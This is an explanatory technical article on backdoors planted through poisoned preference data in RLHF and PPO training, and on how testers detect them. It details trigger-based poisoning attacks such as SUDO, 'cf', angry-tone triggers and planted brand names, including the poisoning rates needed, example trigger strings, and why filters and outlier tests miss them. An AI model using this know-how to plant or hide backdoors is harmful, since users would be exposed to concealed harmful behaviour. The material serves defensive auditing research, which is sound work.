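# Backdoors inserted during reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO: how they arise and how they are tested for

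## RLHF, PPO and what counts as a backdoor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on rewards learned from people's choices between answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern method to experiments in 2017, when researchers used people's choices between clips of gameplay to train software agents to play Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it widely known. Developers use it to teach behaviour that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as being tactful or refusing to help with a crime.

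RLHF uses a modest number of human judgements to shape a model's behaviour even on prompts that nobody judged, so dishonest judgements can also affect those prompts. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed that an annotator who mislabels part of the data can teach a model to comply with harmful requests when a secret word appears in the prompt and to stay safe otherwise. Hidden, conditional behaviour of this kind is a backdoor. The details of the training pipeline determine how a backdoor gets in and what a tester can do about it.

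### The pipeline from SFT to PPO

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic RLHF recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and then, with small changes, for ChatGPT. The recipe starts with a pretrained model, which can only continue a text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT. The resulting SFT model answers questions, but not reliably well.

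The developer then collects preferences by having a person rank several answers that a model wrote to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking is split into pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so honest preference data contains many labels that a second person would reverse, and one odd label is poor evidence of sabotage.

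From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, which gives a prompt and answer a single score. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer. Training minimises a pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

x is the prompt, and r(x, y) is the score for answer y. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person would pick the chosen answer over the rejected one. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

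The reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so a string in the prompt can change which answer wins. The training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. For this reason, a tester learns little from seeing one answer's score fall when a suspicious word is added to the prompt. The tester needs to compare the gap between a good and a bad answer with and without the word.

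In the last step the language model itself, now called the policy, trains against the reward model by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The aim is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E is the average over training prompts x and the policy's answers y. The policy is π, and π₀ is the SFT model, frozen before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's own answers, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. InstructGPT's full objective had a further term that rewarded the policy for continuing to predict pretraining text well.

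This trade-off has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best possible policy gives answer y the probability

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Take two answers that the SFT model finds equally likely, one of which scores a point higher. With β at 0.5 the better answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other; with β at 0.1, about 22,000 times. The solution applies prompt by prompt, so a reward model that reverses its ranking on some prompts has, as its optimum, a policy that reverses its behaviour on them too. Real training only approaches this optimum, and may stop far short of it.

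### What PPO does with one batch

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. One round of PPO training for a language model goes as follows.

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in the batch, and the trainer records the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in it.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The trainer deducts the KL penalty, token by token.
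3. A further network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The trainer subtracts this estimate from the reward that actually followed, and the difference is the advantage. An answer that earned 1.4 where the value function predicted 0.9 has an advantage of +0.5.
4. The trainer adjusts the policy so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within a limit. Then the policy writes a new batch.

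The limit is PPO's distinctive part. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is a small number, typically 0.2. Suppose a well-rewarded token had a probability of 0.10. Once it reaches 0.12, the term goes flat and this sample pushes no further. A badly rewarded token at 0.10 gets no further push below 0.08. In the original experiments, on seven simulated robot tasks, clipping at 0.2 gave an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

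Clipping restrains how far the policy moves in a single round from the policy that generated that round's answers, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty restrains the total distance from the SFT model. Lambert notes that many newer pipelines for reasoning models switch the KL penalty off, so a tester reading a training report should look for both.

PPO also trains only on answers sampled from the policy. An answer that is never sampled receives no reward, however highly the reward model would have scored it.

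### GRPO, DPO and the recipes of recent open models

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. It trains the policy to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by more than a frozen starting model does.

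Open models of 2025 and 2026 rely on these relatives of PPO. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO, and the Olmo 3 release included a preference dataset built for DPO-style training. Like GRPO, Kimi K2's training method samples a group of answers per prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline, but it has its own objective, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses.

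The newest recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, add a stage in which developers merge the skills of separately trained specialist models into one final model by on-policy distillation. The final model writes text, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek V4 matches the specialists' probabilities over the entire vocabulary. It therefore learns the probabilities they give to unlikely tokens as well as likely ones.

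Evidence from PPO experiments therefore applies only partly to these models. Reward models are still used, for example in DeepSeek-R1's last reinforcement learning stage, which used preference reward models alongside rewards that a program can check. For a distilled model, a tester also has to ask about the training history of each teacher.

### Trigger, payload and backdoor

Suppose someone trains a cooking assistant to answer in rhyme only when a prompt contains the invented word "plimsolect". The word is the trigger, the string or feature in the input that switches the backdoor on. A trigger can also be a topic, a language or a date. Rhyming is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on. The backdoor is the payload together with its condition, which someone deliberately trained the assistant to follow.

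The poisoning rate is the share of preference pairs that the attacker altered, so 300 altered pairs out of 10,000 is a rate of 3%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it is a share of. Rando and Tramèr calculate theirs from the harmlessness data alone, where 10% was 4,253 conversations. The same conversations would be a smaller share of a training set that also included other preference data.

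After training, a tester runs a paired-prompt test, asking 200 recipe questions once with the trigger word and once without it. With the word, 170 answers rhyme, so the attack success rate is 85%. Without it, two answers rhyme, or 1%. The rate without the word matters just as much, because an assistant that rhymed in every answer would have an attack success rate of 100% but no backdoor.

A backdoor is, by definition, trained into a model deliberately, which excludes jailbreaks and accidental quirks. A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats the safety training of a model nobody has tampered with. An accidental quirk, such as a model turning curt when a prompt contains many capital letters, may look exactly like a backdoor from outside, but nobody trained it in on purpose. A backdoor need not be malicious. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,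 2026) describes watermarks that developers build into a model as a unique behaviour so that they can recognise copies later. If a secret prompt triggers that behaviour, the watermark is technically a backdoor, and a tester may well find it while looking for a harmful one.

### Where a trigger can enter

An attacker's position in the pipeline decides how much of the training signal is in their hands.

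| Entry point | The attacker controls | The attacker does not control |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator | Their own prompts, trigger included, and their own choices between answers | The answers on offer, other people's labels, and the answers that the policy writes during PPO |
| A public preference dataset | Prompts, both answers and labels in the part they contributed | The developer's other data, and the answers that the policy writes during PPO |
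| Whoever runs the reward function | The score of every answer, throughout training | The wording of the answers and, usually, the choice of prompts |
| An earlier training stage | Prompts and answers together, or the weights themselves | What later training does to the result |

An annotator has only indirect influence over PPO training, because they neither write nor score the answers the policy learns from. The reward model does the scoring. Rando and Tramèr also had to assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage, so that the trigger appears there. This was reasonable for the Anthropic data they worked with, where one person both wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. In InstructGPT, contractors ranked the answers, but the PPO prompts came only from customers of OpenAI's API, with a cap of 200 prompts per user. A hostile contractor would therefore also have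 needed a customer account to get a trigger into that stage. A lone annotator would also have supplied only 2.5% of the rankings if 40 contractors had shared the work equally.

How much influence an attacker gains by poisoning a public preference dataset depends on the training algorithm. With PPO, only the reward model trains on the planted answers, unless the developer also reuses the chosen answers for SFT. With DPO, the policy trains on them directly. Many of these datasets contain no human writing. In Olmo 3's dataset, one Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answers, so a dataset's origin includes the models that wrote it.

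Whoever runs the reward function could try to insert a backdoor without access to the data, because they can make any score depend on a feature of the prompt. The function may be a reward model, a program that checks answers, or another language model acting as judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits passed from a judge to the model in training through the judge's scores alone, in GRPO runs of only 80 steps with 256 short answers each. This is evidence that scores can transmit hidden traits, but it doesn't show that anyone has used them to insert a backdoor, since a hidden trait is not a trigger.

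People at earlier stages of training have the most control. Someone who supplies SFT examples writes both the prompt and the answer, and someone who publishes a modified base model controls everything in it. Open models are particularly exposed because many people in several countries often handle them, and Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to insert a backdoor. In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model began as a copy of an SFT model, the value function began as a copy of the reward model, and the KL penalty measures drift from the SFT model. A trigger planted in the model from which these all derive could therefore be present in the policy, the reward model, the value function and the KL reference when PPO begins.

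### What a tester may hold

A tester with only API access can send prompts and read answers, which is enough to test a known or guessed trigger with paired prompts. But providers often place filters around a model, so a refusal may come from the filter. A provider can also replace the model between two tests. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update of GPT-4o in 2025. The results therefore describe the service at the time of testing.

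An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. With the weights, a tester can run the model without outside filters and as often as the budget allows. The tester can also read the probability of every token, including those the model did not choose, and inspect the activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A payload too rare to appear in a few hundred answers may still show up as a raised probability. But with this level of access the tester has no baseline for normal behavior, so an odd reaction to some string could be a backdoor or simply how that family of models behaves.

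Testers compare the suspect model with a reference model, which is a trusted model, usually the suspect's base model or a clean fine-tune of it. If the label on a download is doubtful, testers also need to check the model's ancestry. Casper and colleagues point to methods that reconstruct a family tree from weights alone and to statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Testers must establish separately that the reference is clean, because if the base model already contained the backdoor, both models will react to the trigger alike and the comparison will show no difference.

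Testers with the fullest access also have the training data and the reward model. They can search the preference pairs for strings that correlate with reversed labels, and measure the score gap between good and bad answers with and without a candidate trigger, before examining the effect of PPO. Few outsiders have this access. Model cards often omit even how much data the developer filtered, and downloadable weights usually come without the reward model used to train them. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its recipe is fully open. Rando and Tramèr also released poisoned reward models together with the language models they trained on them, so testers can try out a method where the right answer is known.

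## How a trigger enters the reward model, and how to test for it there

A clean reward model trained on harmlessness data usually scores a safe answer above a harmful answer to the same prompt. A poisoned one does so only while the trigger is absent. Rando and Tramèr express this inversion as two inequalities, where t is the trigger:

r(x, safe) > r(x, harmful)

r(x + t, safe) < r(x + t, harmful)

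The backdoor is therefore open to testing before any policy exists.

### Why a few reversed labels are enough

To poison a preference pair, the attacker adds the trigger to the prompt and marks the harmful answer as the chosen one. A toy reward model shows what training has to learn from such pairs. Let t be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, let h be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and let the score be

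r = a·t + b·h + c·t·h

The safe answer's lead over the harmful one is then −b on a plain prompt and −(b + c) on a triggered one. The trigger's own bonus, a, cancels because both answers follow the same prompt. Honest pairs push b below zero and poisoned pairs push b + c above zero, so training can fit both only by making c large enough to outweigh b. With b = −2 and c = 4, the safe answer leads by 2 points without the trigger and trails by 2 points with it.

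Honest pairs almost never contain the trigger, so t is 0 for them and only the poisoned pairs determine c. A real reward model is a neural network whose internal features overlap, so the effects of honest and poisoned pairs are less cleanly separated, but the toy model explains why having many honest pairs offers little protection.

Poisoning is much harder without a trigger. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved that, for DPO with a simple class of policies, each flipped label shifts the gradient (the vector used to update the weights) by an amount that does not depend on the current weights. To steer training to a chosen target, the attacker must flip enough labels to cancel the gradient from the honest data, and the minimum number of flips grows in proportion to the size of that gradient.

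Flipping labels at random, without a trigger, can have little effect on a reward model's accuracy. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped 5% of the labels at random when training a reward model with 1 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on a safety benchmark was 92.8%, compared with 92.3% when trained on the original labels.

### What 212 poisoned pairs did

Rando and Tramèr measured how much poisoned data a trigger needs to work. They took the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data, appended the word SUDO to the prompts of a random subset of conversations, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those conversations. They then trained reward models on this data from two sizes of LLaMA-2, Meta's open language model. They defined a reward model's accuracy as the share of about 2,200 test pairs in which it scored the safer answer higher.

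| Poisoning rate | 7B, plain prompts | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, plain prompts | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253 pairs) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

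In the control row, which has no poisoning, SUDO has no effect on the reward model, so the drops in the other rows come from the poisoned training data. Accuracy on prompts without SUDO changes by only one or two percentage points in either direction, and sampling error on 2,200 pairs is about one point.

A model that guessed at random when it saw SUDO would score about 50%. At 42.5%, the 7B model already ranks the harmful answer first more often than not. Completely reversing the rankings of a model that is right 74% of the time would lower its accuracy to about 26%. A score of 27.2% is already close to that floor, which is why poisoning beyond 5% gained the attacker so little.

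Accuracy measures only which answer the reward model scores higher, so Rando and Tramèr also plotted the score gap for each test pair with and without the trigger, SUDO. In clean models, pairs with a wide gap on the plain prompt kept it when the trigger was added. In poisoned models the relationship was negative, meaning that the pairs with the widest gaps on the plain prompt tended to have the widest gaps in the opposite direction with the trigger. This relationship became more strongly negative as the poisoning rate rose.

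The size of the lead matters in the next stage because PPO responds to the difference in reward between answers. The language models trained against these reward models learned the backdoor only when the poisoning rate was about 5% or higher. A tester can therefore find a clear inversion in a reward model even when the policy trained against it behaves normally.

The choice of trigger made little difference. Rando and Tramèr trained further 7B reward models on six other strings:

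- a single dollar sign
- five question marks
- two strings of the kind that never occurs in ordinary text, one of them "chuela2502"
- "BeHarmfulNow", which describes the payload
- the long word "SuperGodModeActivated"

All followed much the same curve as SUDO. A search that covers only strange-looking words would miss a trigger made of ordinary punctuation.

Choosing which examples to poison did not consistently help the attacker. Rando and Tramèr compared random selection with poisoning only the most harmful conversations or only those on a single topic, such as murder. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, random selection did the most damage, with a triggered accuracy of 42.5% against 49.1% and 54.4%. At 3% it did the least, with 38.2% against 29.0% and 30.2%. At 5%, all three methods gave accuracies between 28% and 30%. An auditor therefore cannot count on finding the poisoned pairs among the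 most extreme conversations.

These were simulated attacks on an existing dataset, with no live annotators or quality checks. The reward models were built from SFT models that were also trained on the poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr state that the attack also works with clean SFT data.

### An earlier demonstration and two different attacks

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BadGPT*, had already shown the inversion on a small scale. They used 50,000 IMDB film reviews as the feedback data, GPT-2 as the policy and DistilBERT, a text classifier, as the reward model. The trigger was the string "cf" and the poisoning rate was 10%. The reward model's accuracy on clean data was 92.47%, compared with 92.72% without the attack, and its attack success rate was 97.23%. After reinforcement learning, GPT-2 called negative reviews positive when "cf" appeared in the question, with a success rate of 98.37%.

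The task had only two possible answers, and the attacker controlled the whole training process, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended chat. The paper also gives no attack success rate for the unpoisoned models, so readers cannot tell how often "cf" would have changed an answer without poisoning.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, poisoned reward models without a trigger. They wanted the language model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. They added new pairs instead of flipping labels, using a language model to work the name into a good answer in each pair. They added 3,500 pairs to a Reddit dataset of 349,000 and 2,000 to Anthropic's helpfulness dataset of 44,000.

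They then trained the policy by best-of-N. In each round, the policy generated 32 answers to every prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset met their criterion for success. In the most extreme cases, at least 95% of answers contained the name, even when it was irrelevant to the prompt. Under the definition used here, this is poisoning but not a backdoor, because the payload does not depend on a trigger, and a paired-prompt test would therefore find no difference.

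The experiment does show why a tester needs a clean baseline. The poisoned reward models scored the answer with the planted name above the originally preferred answer about 90% of the time on the Reddit data and 88% on Anthropic's. A clean reward model did so 65% of the time on Reddit's and 22% on Anthropic's. Poisoning therefore raised the rate by about 25 points on the Reddit data and 66 on Anthropic's, even though the poisoned models' rates were nearly equal.

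Baumgärtner and colleagues also replaced each name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola. The 88% fell to 64%, and the 90% to 75%. The reward models had learned the particular name, but part of the preference carried over to similar names. A tester can use the same swap to test how specific a trigger is.

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an angry tone as the trigger, with no fixed wording. The payload is a harmful answer to a violent request. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write about 5,000 angry phrases on different subjects, trained the model on a selection of them, and tested it on phrases it had not seen. The main experiments used DPO.

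With 10% of the data poisoned with angry phrases, LLaMA-3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 85.6% of violent requests that included an unseen angry phrase. A model poisoned with SUDO instead did so 51.2% of the time in the same kind of test, which suggests that training on angry phrases added about 34 points. Dutta and colleagues also ran a smaller test with PPO, in which a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 75.4%, compared with 49.4% for its SUDO counterpart.

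The figures don't show how much the angry tone contributed. Dutta and colleagues report unintended harm in 28.1% of cases for the same 8B model, measured on 200 prompts, only 50 of which were violent requests without a trigger. That is 56 harmful answers, so the model could have answered all 50 of those requests harmfully. A paired-prompt test on the violent requests alone would have measured the tone's effect.

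### Why routine checks miss the poisoning

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs. Those pairs do not contain the trigger, so this accuracy does not show whether the trigger reverses the model's preferences. In the experiments with SUDO, "cf" and planted names, the poisoned reward models did about as well on clean data as unpoisoned ones.

Filters for harmful text also fail, because harmlessness data is supposed to contain harmful requests and answers so that the reward model can learn to score them low. An annotator who swaps two labels adds no new harmful answer. A filter that removed every pair with harmful text would remove the honest examples along with the poisoned ones.

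Filters for odd text work better against a strange string than against natural wording. Dutta and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises a language model. The string SUDO raised it by 59%, while their angry phrases raised it by 2.7%. They also tried three filters on the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. One removes words that make a sentence less fluent, and the other two look for examples that produce unusual activations. Attack success on unseen phrases was 75.8% without a filter and 70.5% to 75.2% with one. They also used GPT-5.2 to inspect the data. It found more poisoned examples when they told it more about the trigger, but a real auditor would rarely have that information.

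Statistical outlier tests can also miss most poisoned pairs. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports an attack on reward models for image generation in which the best test caught 8.6% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, 100 of them poisoned, that test would correctly flag about 9 pairs and wrongly flag about 500. The attack used carefully optimised images with no trigger word, so the result is a reason for caution about outlier tests in general, not an estimate of how well they would detect SUDO.

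### Searching and relabelling the preference data

A fixed trigger leaves a pattern across many pairs even when no single pair looks suspicious. To find the pattern, a tester scores the dataset with a trusted reward model trained on other data and marks each pair where that model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. For each string that occurs in the prompts, the tester then counts the marked pairs whose prompts contain it.

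Suppose the trusted model agrees with honest labels 74% of the time, as the clean 7B model roughly did. It will disagree with 26% of honest pairs and about 74% of reversed ones. Among 212 pairs containing SUDO, honest labels would produce about 55 disagreements, with a standard deviation of about 6. Reversed labels would produce about 157, or 16 standard deviations more. Over the whole dataset of some 42,500 pairs, the disagreement rate would rise only from 26.0% to 26.2%, so the tester needs to group pairs by string to see the reversal.

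The method needs strings that recur often, because some of the 50,000 strings to check will look suspicious by chance. A string with 19 disagreements in 25 occurrences still stands out, since chance produces such a result about once in 4 million strings. A string that occurs only four times cannot stand out, because all four pairs would disagree by chance for about one in 220 such strings, or about 45 in 10,000. The phrases in *GREAT* recur only two to four times each, so a tester would have to group prompts by tone, topic or language and count disagreements for each group.

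These figures are calculations, not experimental results. Baumgärtner and colleagues state that artificial trigger words are easy to find in preference data, but they did not test a search for them. A high count can also occur without poisoning. The trusted model may misjudge a dialect or a subject, and every word typical of it will then appear among the disagreements, so a person has to read the pairs that produced each hit.

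Relabelling means asking new annotators to judge the pairs again without seeing the original labels. Relabelling a random sample is inefficient. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 pairs contains about five poisoned ones, among roughly 270 honest disagreements if people agree 73% of the time. It is more efficient to relabel the pairs that contain a suspicious string, or a batch from each contributor if the dataset records who labelled what. A contributor who reversed every label would disagree with the new annotators on about 36 of 50 pairs, compared with about 14 for an honest contributor. A contributor who reversed only one label in twenty would look honest in such a batch, and only relabelling the pairs that contain the string could expose them.

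Developers can also make the attack harder when they collect the data. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so that a single hostile annotator could not both insert the trigger and reverse the label.

### Rescoring held-out pairs

A tester with access to the reward model can measure the inversion directly. The tester takes answer pairs from outside the training data, scores both answers with and without a candidate string added to the prompt, and counts how often the sign of the gap between the scores changes. As a control, the tester repeats this with a meaningless string of the same length in the same position. The example below uses invented scores for one pair.

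| Prompt | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.8 | 0.3 | +1.5 |
| With control string | 1.0 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| With candidate string | −0.6 | 0.9 | −1.5 |

The control string lowers both scores by about the same amount, so the ranking holds, but the candidate trigger reverses it. One reversal is weak evidence, because almost any string will reverse a few nearly tied pairs, so the tester repeats the comparison on many pairs.

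Suppose the tester has 500 pairs and the reward model ranks 370 of them correctly on the plain prompt. Adding the candidate trigger to the prompt reverses 333 of those 370 rankings, or 90%. Ten control strings reverse between 11 and 19 each, or 3% to 5%. In a clean reward model, the candidate reverses 14. The controls rule out the possibility that any added text would reverse this model's rankings, and the clean model rules out the possibility that the candidate's natural meaning changes the right answer. The tester should also plot each pair's score gap with the candidate against its gap without it. A string that only adds noise mostly reverses pairs with small gaps, while a well-learned trigger also reverses those with the largest gaps.

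*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports this test on the reward model that Rando and Tramèr released with 10% poisoning. Adding the trigger SUDO reversed the model's ranking of 92.5% of the pairs it had ranked correctly in Anthropic's harmlessness data. The figure was 96.9% on TruthfulQA, where each pair has one true and one false answer to a factual question. Although the poisoned pairs were about harmfulness, a tester could have found this model's trigger without any harmful test prompts.

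The same study shows that controls are necessary because reversed rankings alone do not prove sabotage. Three reward models with no known poisoning reversed 38% to 53% of their correct rankings on Anthropic's data after another language model reworded the answers. Adding stock phrases, such as a safety warning, to the answers reversed 33% to 76%. These rates are not a baseline for a random string, because the researchers searched for edits that would succeed and edited the answers, not the prompt. The study's procedure marks a backdoor as confirmed after one reversed pair, which is far too little evidence for an audit.

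The test can find only the triggers that the tester tries. Good candidates include the hits from the data search, every token in the model's vocabulary, punctuation and short phrases. In language models at least, *ToxScreen* (2026) found that trying many candidates and ranking them recovered planted triggers and that gradient-based searches did not. To save computing time, the tester can screen each string on 20 pairs, which takes 40 scores, and run the full test only on strings that reverse several pairs. Screening 50,000 strings this way takes 2 million scores.

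The trigger's position also matters, so the tester should try each string in more than one position. Rando and Tramèr put SUDO at the end of the prompt, as did the rescoring study, while *BadGPT*'s examples had "cf" in the middle of a question. If the suspected trigger is a tone or a topic, the tester rewrites the prompts in that style and uses neutral rewrites of similar length as the control. A negative result applies only to the strings, styles and positions tested.

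A model trained by DPO has no separate reward model, but a tester with its weights and those of its starting model can calculate an implicit score. Rearranging the exact solution for the best policy gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap. The tester computes the first term for the safe and the harmful answer, with and without the candidate trigger, and looks for the same change of sign. The formula is only approximate for a policy trained by PPO.

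*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives some evidence that poisoned DPO leaves such a mark. In its DPO runs, 10% of the training pairs were poisoned. The trigger was any prompt related to AI, and the payload was an unrequested negative opinion of AI. Both models learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but a tester would normally have to see the effect on new pairs.

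### Probing the reward model's internal features

Rescoring shows that a reward model reacts to a string, but not how. To study how, a tester can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or abusive language.

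*SAFER* uses such features to rank preference pairs. For each of its autoencoder's 16,384 features, the researchers compared the total activation on the chosen answers with the total on the rejected ones. They then had GPT-4o rate the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and kept 32. A pair ranks high if its chosen answer activates the safe features and its rejected answer activates the unsafe ones, and low if the pattern is reversed.

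Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs and retraining raised the 1-billion-parameter reward model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% after removing a random 4%. The ranking therefore finds at least some bad labels. Reversed pairs should also rank near the bottom, where an auditor could search them for a shared string, but the study did not test any trigger. The auditor would do better to take the features from a trusted reward model, because one trained on the suspect data may have learned the attacker's preferences.

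*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested the trigger SUDO. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell pairs whose ranking SUDO had reversed from the same pairs without it. On Anthropic's data, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time with autoencoder features and 54.3% with raw activations, barely better than guessing. The researchers also suppressed the 200 features that rose most when SUDO was present. This restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the reversed pairs and kept 95.6% of the clean rankings intact, which is good evidence that SUDO reverses rankings through those features.

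Both methods began with examples of the trigger, so they can confirm and explain a known trigger but not discover an unknown one. The classifiers were also less accurate on changes they were not trained on. On a different reward model, the accuracy of a classifier trained on rewording by GPT-4o fell from 94.6% to 72.5% on rewording by Claude. A classifier trained on SUDO cannot be relied on to recognise another kind of trigger.

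### Separating the reward model's data from the policy's

Developers often use one preference dataset twice, training the SFT model on its chosen answers and the reward model on its pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues propose taking the SFT data and the reward model data from different sources, so that an attacker who poisons one does not automatically poison the other.

Baumgärtner and colleagues re-ranked the answers from their poisoned language models with a clean reward model, which chose the best one for each prompt. After SFT and after the first round of best-of-N, the clean model rarely chose an answer with the planted name, although such answers were available and the poisoned reward model did choose them. Once most of the answers contained the name, the clean model chose them too. The researchers did not retrain any language model on the clean model's choices, so the experiment shows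 that a clean reward model filters out the payload early on, but it does not show what a policy trained with separate data would have learned.

When only the reward model was poisoned, every attack succeeded if the SFT model already produced the planted name in more than 5.3% of its answers. The researchers infer that an attacker who cannot reach the SFT data would probably need a name that the model already uses fairly often.

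A trigger like SUDO depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage. If the PPO prompts come from another source, the reward model may still have the reversed preference, but the trigger may never appear in the policy's training.

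## How PPO passes the trigger on to the language model

A poisoned reward model only scores what the language model writes, so it does not change any answer by itself. The language model learns the trigger only if it writes the payload on triggered prompts often enough for PPO to reward it, and if the extra reward outweighs the KL penalty. In their experiments, Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much poisoned data to change the language model as to reverse many of the reward model's rankings.

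### The best policy under a KL penalty

The exact solution for the best policy shows how strongly the KL penalty resists a payload. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, as before, the quantity to maximise for a single prompt is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sums run over all possible answers and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard tool for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

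r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

which rearranges to

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y) / β + c

where c is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the same result by rewriting the objective as β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* ), where π\* is the solution and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. The policy affects only the KL term, which is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the solution is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers. It therefore also applies to newer training methods that keep the KL penalty.

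*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief about which answers are good and the reward as evidence that updates it. This matters for backdoors because it implies that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

To apply the formula to a backdoor, divide the possible answers into those that contain the payload and those that do not. If every payload answer scores Δ points more than every other answer, then

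final odds of the payload = starting odds × exp( Δ / β )

where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The table uses invented numbers. The payload leads by 2 points on triggered prompts and trails by 2 points on plain ones.

| β | Triggered prompt, payload starts at 1% | Triggered prompt, payload starts at 0.01% | Plain prompt, payload starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
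| 1 | 7% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 69% | under 0.001% |

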